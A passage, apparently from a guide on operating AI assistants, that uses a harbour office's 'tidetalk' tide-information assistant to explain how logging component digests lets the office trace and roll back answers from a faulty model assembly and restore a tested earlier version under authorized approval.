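| System prompt | version 14 | version 15 |
| Search index | harbour notices of 2 March | harbour notices of 9 March |
| Embedding model | 5f20… | b83c… |
| Answer filter | version 6 | version 6 |
| Decoding settings | temperature 0.3 | temperature 0.3 |
| Serving software | container image 1e9d… | container image 64fa… |

To save space, the office can store each list once, hash it, and put only that digest in each log entry, along with the request number, the time and the machine that answered. At 32 bytes each, the digests take up 640 kB a day. The serving program should compute the digests from the files it actually loaded, because copying them from a configuration file would hide the mistakes that the log is meant to reveal.

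To find the affected answers, the office looks up every assembly that contains e17d… and then every request with one of those assembly digests. It finds about 14,000 from the week of the trial and 200,000 from the ten days after it. With only dates, the office would have had to treat all 340,000 answers since 3 March as suspect. It should also look for cached copies of the affected answers, and for conversations that moved from tidetalk 2.0 to tidetalk 1.2, because the older version may have relied on a false tide time that the newer one gave earlier.

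The office then restores the old assembly from its own storage. Restoring only the weights would leave tidetalk 1.2 with the wrong tokenizer and a prompt that nobody had tested with it. The old search index also needs the old embedding model. But that index lacks notices published since 2 March, so the office has to re-index the current notices with that model. The result is a new assembly with its own digest, and the office should run its saved test questions on it before boat owners use it.

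The restored model goes through the same five steps as any other. A policy that normally rejects old versions, as it should, will block tidetalk 1.2 until an authorized person approves it again. After the switch, the office checks that no new log entries refer to e17d…, in case one machine missed the update.

If the office had used a hosted model, it could have logged the version it requested, the version the provider reported and the provider's request number. Those records would have been enough to find the affected answers, but the office could have restored the earlier assembly only if the provider still offered the old version.
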